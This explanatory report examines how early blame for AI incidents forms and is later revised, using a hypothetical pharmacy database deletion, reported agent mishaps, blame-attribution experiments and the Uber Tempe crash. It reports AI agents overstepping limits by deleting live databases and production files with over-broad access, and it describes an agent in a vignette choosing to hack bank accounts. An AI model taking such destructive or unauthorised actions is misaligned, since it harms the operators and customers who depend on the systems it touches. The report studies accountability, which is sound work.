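# Early Blame Verdicts on AI Incidents: How They Form and How Often They Are Overturned

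## What an early blame verdict is and what counts as overturning it

An early blame verdict is a public statement that names who or what caused an incident before a formal investigation has reported. After an AI incident, companies, ministers, police forces, reporters and lawyers often issue one within hours or days. A formal investigation, meaning an inquiry with defined powers, access to evidence and a written finding on cause, often takes a year or more, if anyone holds one at all. In the meantime, people act on the early verdict by switching off a product, sacking an engineer, or failing to fix a fault that nobody has mentioned.

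### An invented incident

In a hypothetical case, a mail-order pharmacy uses an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out tasks by itself, to maintain its customer database. One night the agent deletes 41,000 customer records, and some patients miss their medicine. An investigator can demand logs from everyone, which is the least realistic part of the example.

| When | Who speaks | Statement | What the speaker has to go on |
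|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 1 | The pharmacy's automated monitor | Alert: mass deletion from the agent's account | Account name, time, number of records |
| Hour 1 | The agent, when an engineer questions it | "I deleted the live records. This was my mistake." | The text of its own session |
| Hour 5 | The pharmacy, as operator | The AI agent malfunctioned | The alert and the agent's apology |
| Hour 9 | The press | "Rogue AI wipes patient records" | The pharmacy's statement |
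| Day 2 | The agent's developer | User error: the customer set the permissions too wide | Its own usage logs, but few of the pharmacy's settings |
| Day 3 | A minister, after police open a file | Hackers probably took over the agent | A telephone briefing |
| Day 8 | Lawyers for the patients | Both companies caused this through negligence | Their clients' injuries and the statements above |
| Week 6 | The investigator, in a preliminary report | A sequence of events, with no finding on cause | Logs from both companies |

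The final report comes in month 14 and finds that there was no intruder. An engineer had told the agent to clear out the test accounts. The agent's password opened both the test database and the live one, and the agent mistook the live database for the test one. The developer's product ran bulk deletions without asking anyone to confirm them. The backups were on the same server, so the same command erased them.

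Neither the pharmacy nor the developer necessarily lied. The pharmacy saw its agent delete the records, and the developer saw a customer with reckless settings. Each described the part of the event it could see, and each had a commercial reason not to investigate further.

### Which statements count, and who makes them

The statements by the pharmacy, the newspaper, the developer, the minister and the lawyers are all early blame verdicts. The monitor's alert and the preliminary report are not, because they give facts without naming a cause. The agent's apology becomes an early blame verdict as soon as somebody publishes it. A statement with a hedge such as "probably" still counts, since listeners tend to remember the culprit better than the hedge. A statement that only rules something out ("this was not a cyberattack") does not count, since it leaves the culprit unnamed.

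Most of these speakers have real counterparts. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported a case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and then blamed itself. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, described a coding agent that did the damage in nine seconds and then produced an apology. Such confessions are poor evidence because they come from the system under suspicion, and a model can write a fluent account of its mistake whether or not the account matches what went on inside it. The account is also unlikely to cover matters outside the model's session, such as who set its permissions. In a subheading, Antipov drew a lesson about the consequences of unlimited permissions, which is a point about the developer who granted them.

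Headlines about the same event can assign blame differently. In October 2026 an agent reportedly erased the final cut of a season of a Swedish reality show. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, blamed the agent. The technology site Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, added that the agent was working unsupervised and that somebody had given it access to the production server. Both headlines can be accurate, but the second suggests that people may share the blame.

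A month later, between 12 and 16 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, the US air traffic network and JPMorgan Chase. On the evening of 16 November the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, reported that Mullin's source was an unnamed contact in the technology industry. Microsoft, Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, each gave a different explanation, and none blamed AI. The AI critic Gary Marcus shared the contact's intuition but doubted that anyone had fully investigated any of the failures.

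A day after Mullin spoke, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, gave another account, saying that companies were patching security holes on a much larger scale than before. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that one reason for the patching is that AI models have found thousands of new holes. AI may therefore still be a cause, but a less direct one than in Mullin's account. Clayton said that officials had looked closely at the outages, but he was speaking in an interview, not presenting a written finding, so his account is another early verdict rather than a test of Mullin's. The FAA was still looking for the root cause of its own failure when Mullin spoke.

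### Four fates

An early verdict can have one of four outcomes. A *reversal* is a later finding that rejects the cause or culprit named first. A *redistribution* keeps the first culprit but adds others or changes how much blame each receives. A *confirmation* agrees with the early verdict in substance. A verdict that no formal investigation examined is *untested* and may still be correct.

The final report in the pharmacy case contains three of these outcomes. It reverses the minister's verdict, since there were no hackers. It redistributes the pharmacy's and the developer's verdicts, because the agent did err and the permissions were too wide, but neither was the whole cause. It confirms the lawyers' claim that the conduct of both companies led to the loss, though it does not say whether either was negligent. Without an investigator, all of these verdicts would have stayed untested.

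A reversal applies to a verdict rather than an incident, so anyone calculating a reversal rate has to decide which of the two to count. The line between confirming a verdict and redistributing blame can also be unclear. If an early statement blames a manufacturer, and the final report blames the manufacturer but adds a sentence about a lax regulator, a strict reader will call that redistribution and a generous one will call it confirmation. Both readings are defensible, so a percentage means little until whoever calculated it explains how they separated the two.

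### Why "user error" and "AI error" can both be true

The deletion at the pharmacy required an agent that mistook one database for the other, a password that opened both, and a product that asked for no confirmation. If any one of these had been absent, the records would have survived. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/572* (2020), which sets the format of railway investigators' reports in Europe, uses a similar test. It defines a causal factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose removal would in all likelihood have prevented the occurrence. All three items meet that definition. Because the password was a user error and the mix-up was an AI error, the two companies could argue for years without either saying anything false.

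Better backups would not have prevented the deletion, but they would have made it less harmful. Under the railway rules, this makes the backups a contributing factor, meaning something that makes an occurrence more likely, faster or more severe, but whose removal would not have prevented it. If we describe the occurrence as "permanent loss of the records" instead of "deletion", the backups become a causal factor. The rules also define a systemic factor as a causal or contributing factor of an organisational, managerial, societal or regulatory kind that is likely to affect similar events in future. If the pharmacy habitually gave every program the same master password, that habit would be a systemic factor.

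This explains why a verdict that names one culprit is easy to redistribute and hard to reverse. An investigator can redistribute it by finding one more factor that made a difference, and a complicated system nearly always has one. Reversing it requires showing that the named culprit made no difference at all, which is hard when the culprit was on the scene and typed the command. The verdicts most vulnerable to outright reversal are those that, like the minister's, place someone on the scene who was never there. These points follow from the definitions, but how often verdicts are redistributed or reversed in practice is an empirical question.

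*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the idea of a causal chain to AI agents. It distinguishes system factors (training, design, and the software that connects a model to its tools), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (the agent misreads something or decides badly). The cognitive error is closest to the harm, but it arises because of the other two. At the pharmacy, the mix-up was the cognitive error, the over-broad password was a contextual factor, and the missing confirmation step was a system factor. "AI error" therefore tends to name the last link in the chain, the one everyone can see in the first hour.

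To reach the earlier links, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it used. Outsiders seldom have these, and even the developer may not know what caused an incident. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" when combined.

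### Fact, cause and liability

Early statements tend to mix what happened, what caused it and who is liable. At hour five, all that was known was that the agent had deleted the records. The statement "The AI agent malfunctioned" combined that fact with a theory of the cause (a defect in the agent) and a suggestion that the developer was liable.

Accident investigators separate facts, causes and liability. The best-known of them is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents in other kinds of transport. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* reports the fact that four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing when the airline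 received the aircraft. The NTSB identified the cause as Boeing's failure to give its factory staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the company's process for removing and reinstalling parts. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance of Boeing as a contributing factor, and it did not rule on liability. Its report on the accident appeared on 24 June 2025, more than seventeen months later.

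The statement about Boeing's failure is what the NTSB calls a *probable cause*, its formal statement of why an accident happened. "Probable" means that the evidence may fall short of proof, and the NTSB's investigation rules allow for "one or more probable causes" (NTSB, 2022). The FAA's part is a *contributory factor*, one of several conditions or acts that investigators record as having helped to cause an accident. That usage is looser than the railway definition, and reports from different bodies do not always classify the same item the same way.

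A *preliminary report* stops short of all this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigations, treats it as a way to release early data promptly. Investigators can still act before they have settled on a cause. Less than six weeks after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB identified a hazard and publicly called for more distance between helicopters and airliners there. It left its verdict until the investigation ended, a year after the collision.

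### Why safety investigators stay out of court

The European Union regulation prohibits safety investigations from apportioning blame or liability, and it does not treat identifying a cause as assigning fault. The NTSB likewise describes its investigations as fact-finding with no adverse parties.

Part of the reason is conflict of interest. The NTSB began in 1967 inside the US Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent in 1974 because the department regulates the systems whose weaknesses an accident may expose. The Alaska Airlines case supports that decision, because the FAA, which belongs to the department, was part of the explanation. The European Union gives a similar reason for keeping investigators independent, and also cites the risk of outside interference in findings on cause. Another reason is that engineers will be less candid in an interview if they expect to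 hear it read back in a damages trial.

US law protects the arrangement by limiting both who decides probable cause and how NTSB reports can be used in court. Under *Title 49—Transportation*, the relevant part of the US Code, other federal agencies may take part in an NTSB investigation but have no vote on probable cause. If the Attorney General finds signs of an intentional crime, the FBI takes over the lead. Another provision of *Title 49—Transportation* bars the use of any part of an NTSB report in a civil action for damages over the accident. Lawyers disagree about how much this excludes. The law firm CSH Law, in *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court*, holds that at most the factual portions are admissible, and never the probable cause. A federal court in Washington State was stricter, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert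 Opinion That Relied On It*. The judge excluded a report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite the argument that factual information was admissible.

The law separates cause from liability more clearly than newspapers do, where "Boeing's failure to provide adequate training" reads as blame whatever the statute says. The distinction still affects how to score an early verdict. If the pharmacy pays its patients and everyone signs a settlement, that resolves liability without testing the verdicts on cause.

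### Other bodies that handle AI incidents

The other main bodies in this report have narrower tasks than the NTSB. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road vehicle safety in the United States and looks mainly for defects that justify a recall. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports that anyone can add to. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's own definition, which covers "alleged" harm in which an AI system is "implicated". The AI Incidents Monitor is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and gathers cases from news media that it considers reputable. An entry in either collection is therefore evidence that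 somebody has blamed an AI system or reported harm from one, and it may be based only on an early statement like the one made at hour five.

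## Experiments on how people and investigators assign blame

In a typical experiment on blame, researchers write a vignette (a short account of an invented accident), change one detail between groups of readers, and ask each group who caused the harm and who deserves blame. If the researchers assign the versions at random, a clear difference between the groups' ratings is probably due to the changed detail. Much like a minister or reporter on the first day of an incident, the readers judge quickly from someone else's account with few details.

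### Knowing how it ended

Anyone who issues an early blame verdict already knows that the harm happened. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once we know an outcome, that it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving readers a history of an obscure nineteenth-century war and telling some of them how it ended. Those readers rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

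*Outcome bias* is the related habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor's decision to perform a risky operation. The odds were the same in both versions, but the patient recovered in one and died in the other. Readers thought worse of the decision when the patient died.

After an AI agent deletes a database, a permission setting that nobody had thought about looks like an obvious danger, and the engineer who chose it looks careless. A fair judge would ask what the engineer could have known beforehand. In nearly all the AI experiments below, every participant knew that the harm had happened, so hindsight may well inflate their blame ratings, and these experiments can't show by how much.

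### Disapproval and cause

The psychologist Mark Alicke proposed in his *culpable control model*, published in 2000, that people assign blame by judging how much control an actor had over the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, describe the model's three kinds of control: whether the actor chose the behaviour freely, how far the behaviour physically brought about the harm, and whether the actor wanted and foresaw the result. Alicke also proposed that people who dislike an actor's conduct raise their estimate of the actor's causal role.

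In Alicke's best-known test of this, from 1992, people read about a driver who sped home and crashed. Some were told that he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide cocaine. Those who read the cocaine version were more likely to name the driver as the main cause of the crash, although his reason for hurrying had no physical effect on it.

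The experiment favours Alicke's explanation over one that doesn't involve dislike, which is that most accidents have many necessary conditions and people tend to pick out the one that broke a rule. The driver broke the speed limit in both versions, and the additional offence had nothing to do with the collision. If Alicke is right, people's judgments about what caused an accident may partly reflect their judgments of character. A developer who calls a customer's settings "reckless" would then make the customer look like a bigger cause of the incident as well as a worse person.

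### When the driver and the car both fail

The largest set of experiments on shared human and machine control concerns cars. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad and Levine, 2020) describes a car with a primary driver, who drives, and a secondary driver, who is supposed to step in if the primary driver errs. Either could be a human or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the secondary driver swerves off a safe course and kills a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver has erred. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver stays on a fatal course and the secondary driver does nothing, so both have erred.

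When only one driver erred, readers blamed that driver. In the first study, with 786 US participants, making the error raised a driver's blame by about 64 points on a 100-point scale, and whether the driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, readers assigned the human about 17 points more blame than the machine.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same paper, gives the averages behind that gap. A machine's blame score was about 68 when it shared the car with another machine, but only 53 or 57, depending on its role, when it shared the car with a human. The human's score barely depended on the partner. It was about 74 with another human and 73 or 78 with a machine.

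These results only partly fit the best-known idea in the field, the *moral crumple zone*. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term to describe how the human nearest to a machine can take the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In these data, readers blamed the machine less but did not clearly blame the human more. Total blame could fall because readers rated each party on a separate scale.

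The gap was also much smaller in some of the later studies.

| Study by Awad and Levine | Participants analysed | Extra blame for the human when both erred (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain vignette | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Plain vignette, repeated | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Dilemma: one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Vignette laid out as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. News article, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

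The last row is probably the best guide to how the American public would react, since it combines realistic text with a representative sample. The direction held in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, so the effect seems real, but a 2.6-point gap is of little use for predicting what any one reader will think. Awad and Levine warn that juries could be too lenient with manufacturers, but this is harder to accept with a gap of 2.6 points than with the earlier gap of about 17.

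A second problem with blaming the human is that people are bad at taking over suddenly from a machine. Avery (2022) attributes this to complacency, inattention, fading skills and too much trust in automation. Avery cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, saying that the AI handed control to the safety driver at the last second.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public makes allowances for this. They gave 250 licensed drivers one of five stories each. In every story, the car has driven itself without trouble for a long time, then encounters something it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails, and the car crashes. The driver had been paying attention in one version, and looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming in the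 others.

Readers understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to respond, but they still blamed the driver. In the regression, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Distraction raised the driver's rating by about 10 points, and readers did not blame a driver less for mind wandering than for listening to a podcast. Many readers explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and hadn't done it. Of the 250 readers, 137 had never driven a partially automated car and another 64 rarely did.

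The paper's full title describes these as crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid". Beckers and colleagues based that judgement on research into human attention, but their readers didn't fully share it. The regression implies that readers rated a distracted driver's ability to take over at a little above 40 out of 100, which is poor but well above zero. Distraction is also an awkward way to vary ability, because looking for a podcast makes a driver both less able to take over and more at fault. The researchers partly address this by holding the level of distraction constant in the regression. Readers' ratings of the driver's ability still had no detectable effect on blame, so the main finding holds.

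### Studies that find the opposite

Other researchers have found that people blame the machine more. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, a Society for Risk Analysis press release, describes experiments by Peng Liu and Du on semi-automated cars. Participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver. *The Double Standard of Ownership*, a 2025 paper on blame for people and their property, cites several teams, including Hong and colleagues, who found that people often blame self-driving cars more than they blame humans for similar accidents.

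Part of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Hong compared a machine in one accident with a human in another, whereas Awad and Levine's headline result compares a human and a machine in the same accident. Their data also allow a comparison across accidents, because the second study included a car driven only by a human and a car driven only by a machine. Both drivers scored about 76. The 17-point gap disappears when each driver is alone, but the machine still doesn't get more blame than the human, unlike in Hong's study.

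The way researchers ask about blame also affects the results. In experiments by Joo, reported in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, people blamed an AI more if they thought it had a humanlike mind. Joo sometimes encouraged this impression by giving the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. When participants had to divide blame between the parties, the company's share fell as the AI's rose, but the company's score did not fall when they rated each party separately. A finding that AI "takes the blame" from its maker may therefore result from asking participants to divide the blame. This can't explain the high scores for human drivers in the car studies, because both teams used separate scales.

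Carro and Lagnado's experiments suggest that blame depends most on the role each party plays. In all of them, a human or an AI agent hacks bank accounts. In one version, a user tells the agent to do it. In another, the user only asks the agent to make money, and the agent picks hacking as the method. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

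| Who did what | Blame for the human (0–100) | Blame for the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

The second row supports the headline "people blame the AI more", and the other three support the opposite. Readers put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime when the other party had asked only for money. When one party ordered the crime and the other committed it, readers put most of the blame on the human, whether the human gave the order or carried it out.

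In all four roles, a human scored at least 20 points higher than an AI in the same one. A human who chose to hack scored 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice. A human who followed an order to hack scored 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did so. The gaps are large, but their exact sizes deserve some caution because the comparisons are across separately recruited groups rather than within a single randomised sample.

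This is the opposite of what Hong found for cars, and the subject matter may explain the difference. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, which people may think requires a mind. A crash is usually a failure of skill, and people may expect more skill from a machine than from a person. I would not rely much on this explanation without a direct test. Carro and Lagnado cite other work in which people blamed humans and AI about equally in healthcare and blamed a robot less than a human in farming, so the field of use matters somehow.

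None of this explains why Liu and Du, who also studied shared control of a car, got the opposite result from Awad and Levine. The difference could come from the wording of the vignettes or from the people surveyed. Giving both sets of vignettes to one sample would help show which.

### AI agents and chatbots at work

Carro and Lagnado also added a developer who had skipped safety testing to the version in which the agent chooses to hack. Readers then rated the user as significantly less of a cause, while the AI's ratings hardly changed. In another experiment, they kept the events the same but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, again compared with a separate sample. If real audiences respond the same way, a company can shift blame away from its customer or itself by choosing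 how many parts of the system to name.

Readers of these vignettes know exactly who did what, but that is usually in dispute when people reach an early verdict. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people in which it was unclear which member of a two-member team was at fault. The team worked at a bank and had mishandled loan applications, for example by discriminating against some applicants. One member was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI.

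On a 100-point scale, people held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI. The difference was small in the first study, at about 0.25 standard deviations, and between 0.4 and 0.7 in the others. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which statistically accounted for the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies (publish their analysis plan in advance), which leaves more room for chance findings, although four results in the same direction are reassuring.

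The severity of the harm made little difference. The human working with an AI scored 65 when the mistake was a filing error and 66 when it was falsification and irresponsible lending. This is some evidence against a strong outcome bias, but the story changed the conduct as well as the harm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harm.

People seem to assign blame according to who had control when a story makes that clear, and to lean towards blaming the human when they have to guess. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports a vignette about a legal decision in which the AI's involvement was low, moderate or high. As the AI's involvement rose from low to high, the human's rated responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale and the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. The descriptions also specified how much authority the human kept, so readers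 may just have been repeating what they had read.

One of the Nyilasy results looks doubtful outside a vignette. Participants who imagined themselves as the human in the team still took more responsibility when their partner was an AI. But in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who actually used ChatGPT to answer questions tended to claim the credit for correct answers and assign responsibility for errors to the AI. I would trust the students' behaviour more as a guide to what an operator will say after a real incident, because imagining that you made a mistake has no consequences.

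The experiment most similar to the pharmacy case in the previous section comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping using a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Each juror divided 100 points of fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the points again.

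Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors gave it some fault in 37% of the data-loss verdicts and 10% of the weight-loss verdicts. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault for the data loss because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first", and put no separate blame on the company because it "wasn't directly involved". The blame jurors gave was, at most, weakly related to how humanlike they considered the AI systems they used in daily life.

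After the AI was removed from the list, jurors had to reassign its share of the blame. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 10 points, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the company should answer for its product, it takes on the AI's 15 points and rises to 55, while the victim stays at 10 and the user at 35. Nguyen and colleagues call any shortfall from that 55 "leakage" to the victim or the user. By this standard, blame leaked in 71 of 97 verdicts (73%).

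I think that figure overstates the problem, because a juror who keeps the remaining parties in the same proportions also raises everyone's share, without changing their opinion of the victim. Someone with *s* points before the AI's *a* points are removed has 100 × *s* / (100 − *a*) points afterwards, which gives roughly 12, 47 and 41 in the example. Measured against these proportional shares, blame leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. In one of them, a juror who started from the division above ended with 25, 30 and 45, so the company's share fell by 10 points when the AI was removed, while the victim's more than doubled.

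The researchers later showed jurors how their percentages would turn into money under various legal rules. Few jurors moved a verdict across a threshold that would change who had to pay. Those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or assumption about the facts, without mentioning the money. This resembles Alicke's claim because people seem to adjust their account of what happened to fit a conclusion they reached on other grounds.

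### The grip of the first account

An early verdict also continues to influence people who hear it after they learn more. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Unlike the number on the wheel, a company's statement about an incident is relevant information, so people should adjust their views towards it to some extent. But they may not revise those views enough when they learn more.

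The wording of a report can influence whom readers initially blame, even if it doesn't name a culprit. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, asks why people say "a car hit a person" when nobody would say "a hammer hit a person". The question came from a 2019 experiment by Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, in which participants read differently worded news reports of a pedestrian's death. According to BikePGH's tip sheet for journalists, *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), text that focused on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%. Putting the crash in the context of other crashes increased readers' support for pavements, crossings and lower speed limits.

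Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019), advising reporters in *Op-Ed*, single out sentences saying that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk. Such a sentence is usually true, but it leads readers to imagine the pedestrian crossing elsewhere and surviving, when there may have been no crosswalk nearby. "The agent was working unsupervised" prompts a similar thought about an AI incident. No one seems to have run the Goddard experiment on headlines about AI agents, though it would be cheap.

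People can keep relying on a first account even after its source retracts it, which is called the *continued influence effect*. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that a closet held cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. When asked afterwards about things like the thick smoke or the intensity of the fire, many participants still drew on the paint and gas, although they remembered the correction.

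Johnson and Seifert found that a false claim kept its influence even when they corrected it immediately, before participants had much chance to infer anything from it. This counts against the theory that the influence persists because people build a chain of inferences on the claim and then can't trace and undo them all. The researchers also found that a discredited item kept its influence when it supplied a cause for the fire, but not when the messages mentioned it only in passing. People apparently keep relying on the paint because without it the fire has no explanation. When the correction came with another cause, such as evidence of arson, participants relied on the paint much less.

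*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that when researchers explained in detail beforehand how retracted claims continue to influence people, participants relied on such a claim less but did not stop. A general reminder that facts in the news may be unchecked reduced this reliance less. Some reliance remained even when participants received both the detailed warning and an alternative cause.

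After an AI incident, "we no longer believe the agent malfunctioned" is a weak correction, even if it is honest. Corrections work best when they name another cause. An organisation that withdraws a hasty verdict after three days seldom has another cause to name, and may be tempted to announce one before it has enough evidence.

### Working investigators

MacLean (2010), a doctoral dissertation on industrial accidents, began with a survey of working investigators. They usually knew the people, jobs and equipment involved in the accidents they investigated, and they thought this knowledge mostly helped them.

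MacLean then ran mock investigations of an industrial accident, one with undergraduates and one with professional investigators. Participants first learned the safety history of either a worker or a piece of equipment. In the 2013 journal version, MacLean, Brimacombe and Lindsay reported that this knowledge biased participants' judgements. Participants also generally favoured human causes. The professionals investigated in a more sophisticated way than the students but were still biased despite their experience. A short lesson on *tunnel vision*, the habit of settling on one explanation and looking only for evidence that supports it, reduced the bias.

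A good investigator considers a machine's record, because a machine that has failed twice before is more likely to have failed a third time. But it does harm when investigators let that record determine which evidence they collect. An investigator who has read "Rogue AI wipes patient records" may ask for the agent's session logs first and the backup configuration last or not at all.

Samples of professionals are small because there are few of them and they are busy. OHS (2024) describes a test in which 40 investigators, with an average of five and a half years in their role, ran a mock inquiry into a death at a remote site. Bunn (2020), in *Making Sure Investigators Get It Right*, points out that researchers have studied the errors of people involved in accidents far more than the errors of those who investigate them. I know of no test on people who investigate AI incidents for a living,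 and there are still very few such people.

### What vignettes leave out

Researchers decide what happened in a vignette, so readers can judge it harshly or leniently but can't be wrong about the facts. These experiments therefore can't measure how often early verdicts are correct or how often a later inquiry would reverse them. Even the claim that people blame human drivers "too much" depends on a standard that the researchers supply. Beckers and colleagues openly state their standard that responsibility should not exceed the ability to act, but many lawyers would say that a driver who promised to watch the road is responsible for not watching it.

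The reader also doesn't have to find anything out. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) object that real investigators must decide what information to seek before they can interpret it, and that earlier studies of bias skipped this step. They used simulated investigations instead, as MacLean later did. An early verdict may do the most damage at the skipped step, because investigators can't weigh a log that was never requested.

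Awad and Levine acknowledge that their participants knew the crashes were invented, and that real news comes with upsetting details, opinion columns and the views of community leaders. They argue, plausibly, that hypothetical stories distort what people say they would do themselves more than how they judge strangers. Their weaker defence is that the press focused on the human drivers in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash of 2018, which they treat as a sign that their results hold in the real world. But the earlier version of the paper presents the reaction to the Tesla crash as a reason for asking the question, and a case that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it. That leaves only the Uber crash, a single case that happened after the first two studies.

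Hardly any of the participants in these experiments had a stake in who was blamed, either. Most were online volunteers who earned a small fee and would never meet the driver, the user or the company. The students with ChatGPT were the main exception, because they had their own mistakes to explain away. Real early verdicts often come from people with a product to defend, a colleague to protect or a minister to brief.

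## Automated-vehicle crashes: first statements and later findings

Automated driving is the best area for comparing first statements with later findings because it has the longest record of formal investigation of any branch of AI. Police attend crashes on public roads, governments already employ crash investigators, and the cars record their own speed, steering and pedal positions. Over a decade, NHTSA alone opened 46 special investigations into crashes of Teslas using self-driving or driver-assistance technology, according to *A Tesla on autopilot just killed a woman* (Condon, 2026).

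The cases involve two main kinds of system. Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, are driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to watch the road and remain fully responsible for the driving. A Waymo robotaxi drives itself within a limited area, with nobody at the wheel. After a crash, Tesla can nearly always point to a driver who had agreed to pay attention, while a robotaxi company has to point to someone outside the car, usually a pedestrian or another driver.

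### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The next day Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. Jenkins (2018), in *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault*, reported that Moir was relying on footage from the car's own cameras and the operator's statement that it had happened "like a flash", both of which came from Uber's side.

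The Drive's *Uber May Not Be at Fault in Fatal Self-Driving Car Accident* quotes Moir more fully: "I suspect preliminarily it appears that the Uber would likely not be at fault". The headlines kept one of the four hedges in that sentence. Moir was much less careful about whether anyone could have avoided the crash, which she called "very clear", and she turned out to be most wrong about this.

The main problem was the video, because a dashboard camera makes unlit areas look darker than they do to a human eye, so Herzberg seems to appear suddenly. The blog AZ Bike Law, which collected the local coverage and police findings, describes a simulation that police ran a few days after the crash. In that evening's lighting, a pedestrian with a bicycle was visible from between 637 and 818 feet away, a distance the car would cover in 10 to 12 seconds at its approach speed of 45 mph. The first reports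 also made Uber look worse by saying the car was going 38 mph in a 35 mph zone, when the limit in its direction was 45.

By June 2018, Moir's own department had contradicted her. Its 318-page report called the crash "entirely avoidable" and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 43 feet short of Herzberg. Phone records suggested that Vasquez had been streaming a television show.

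The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) was published twenty months after the crash. The driving system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, stopping would have required harder braking than its design permitted. Uber had limited the braking because it relied on the operator to handle emergencies. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact.

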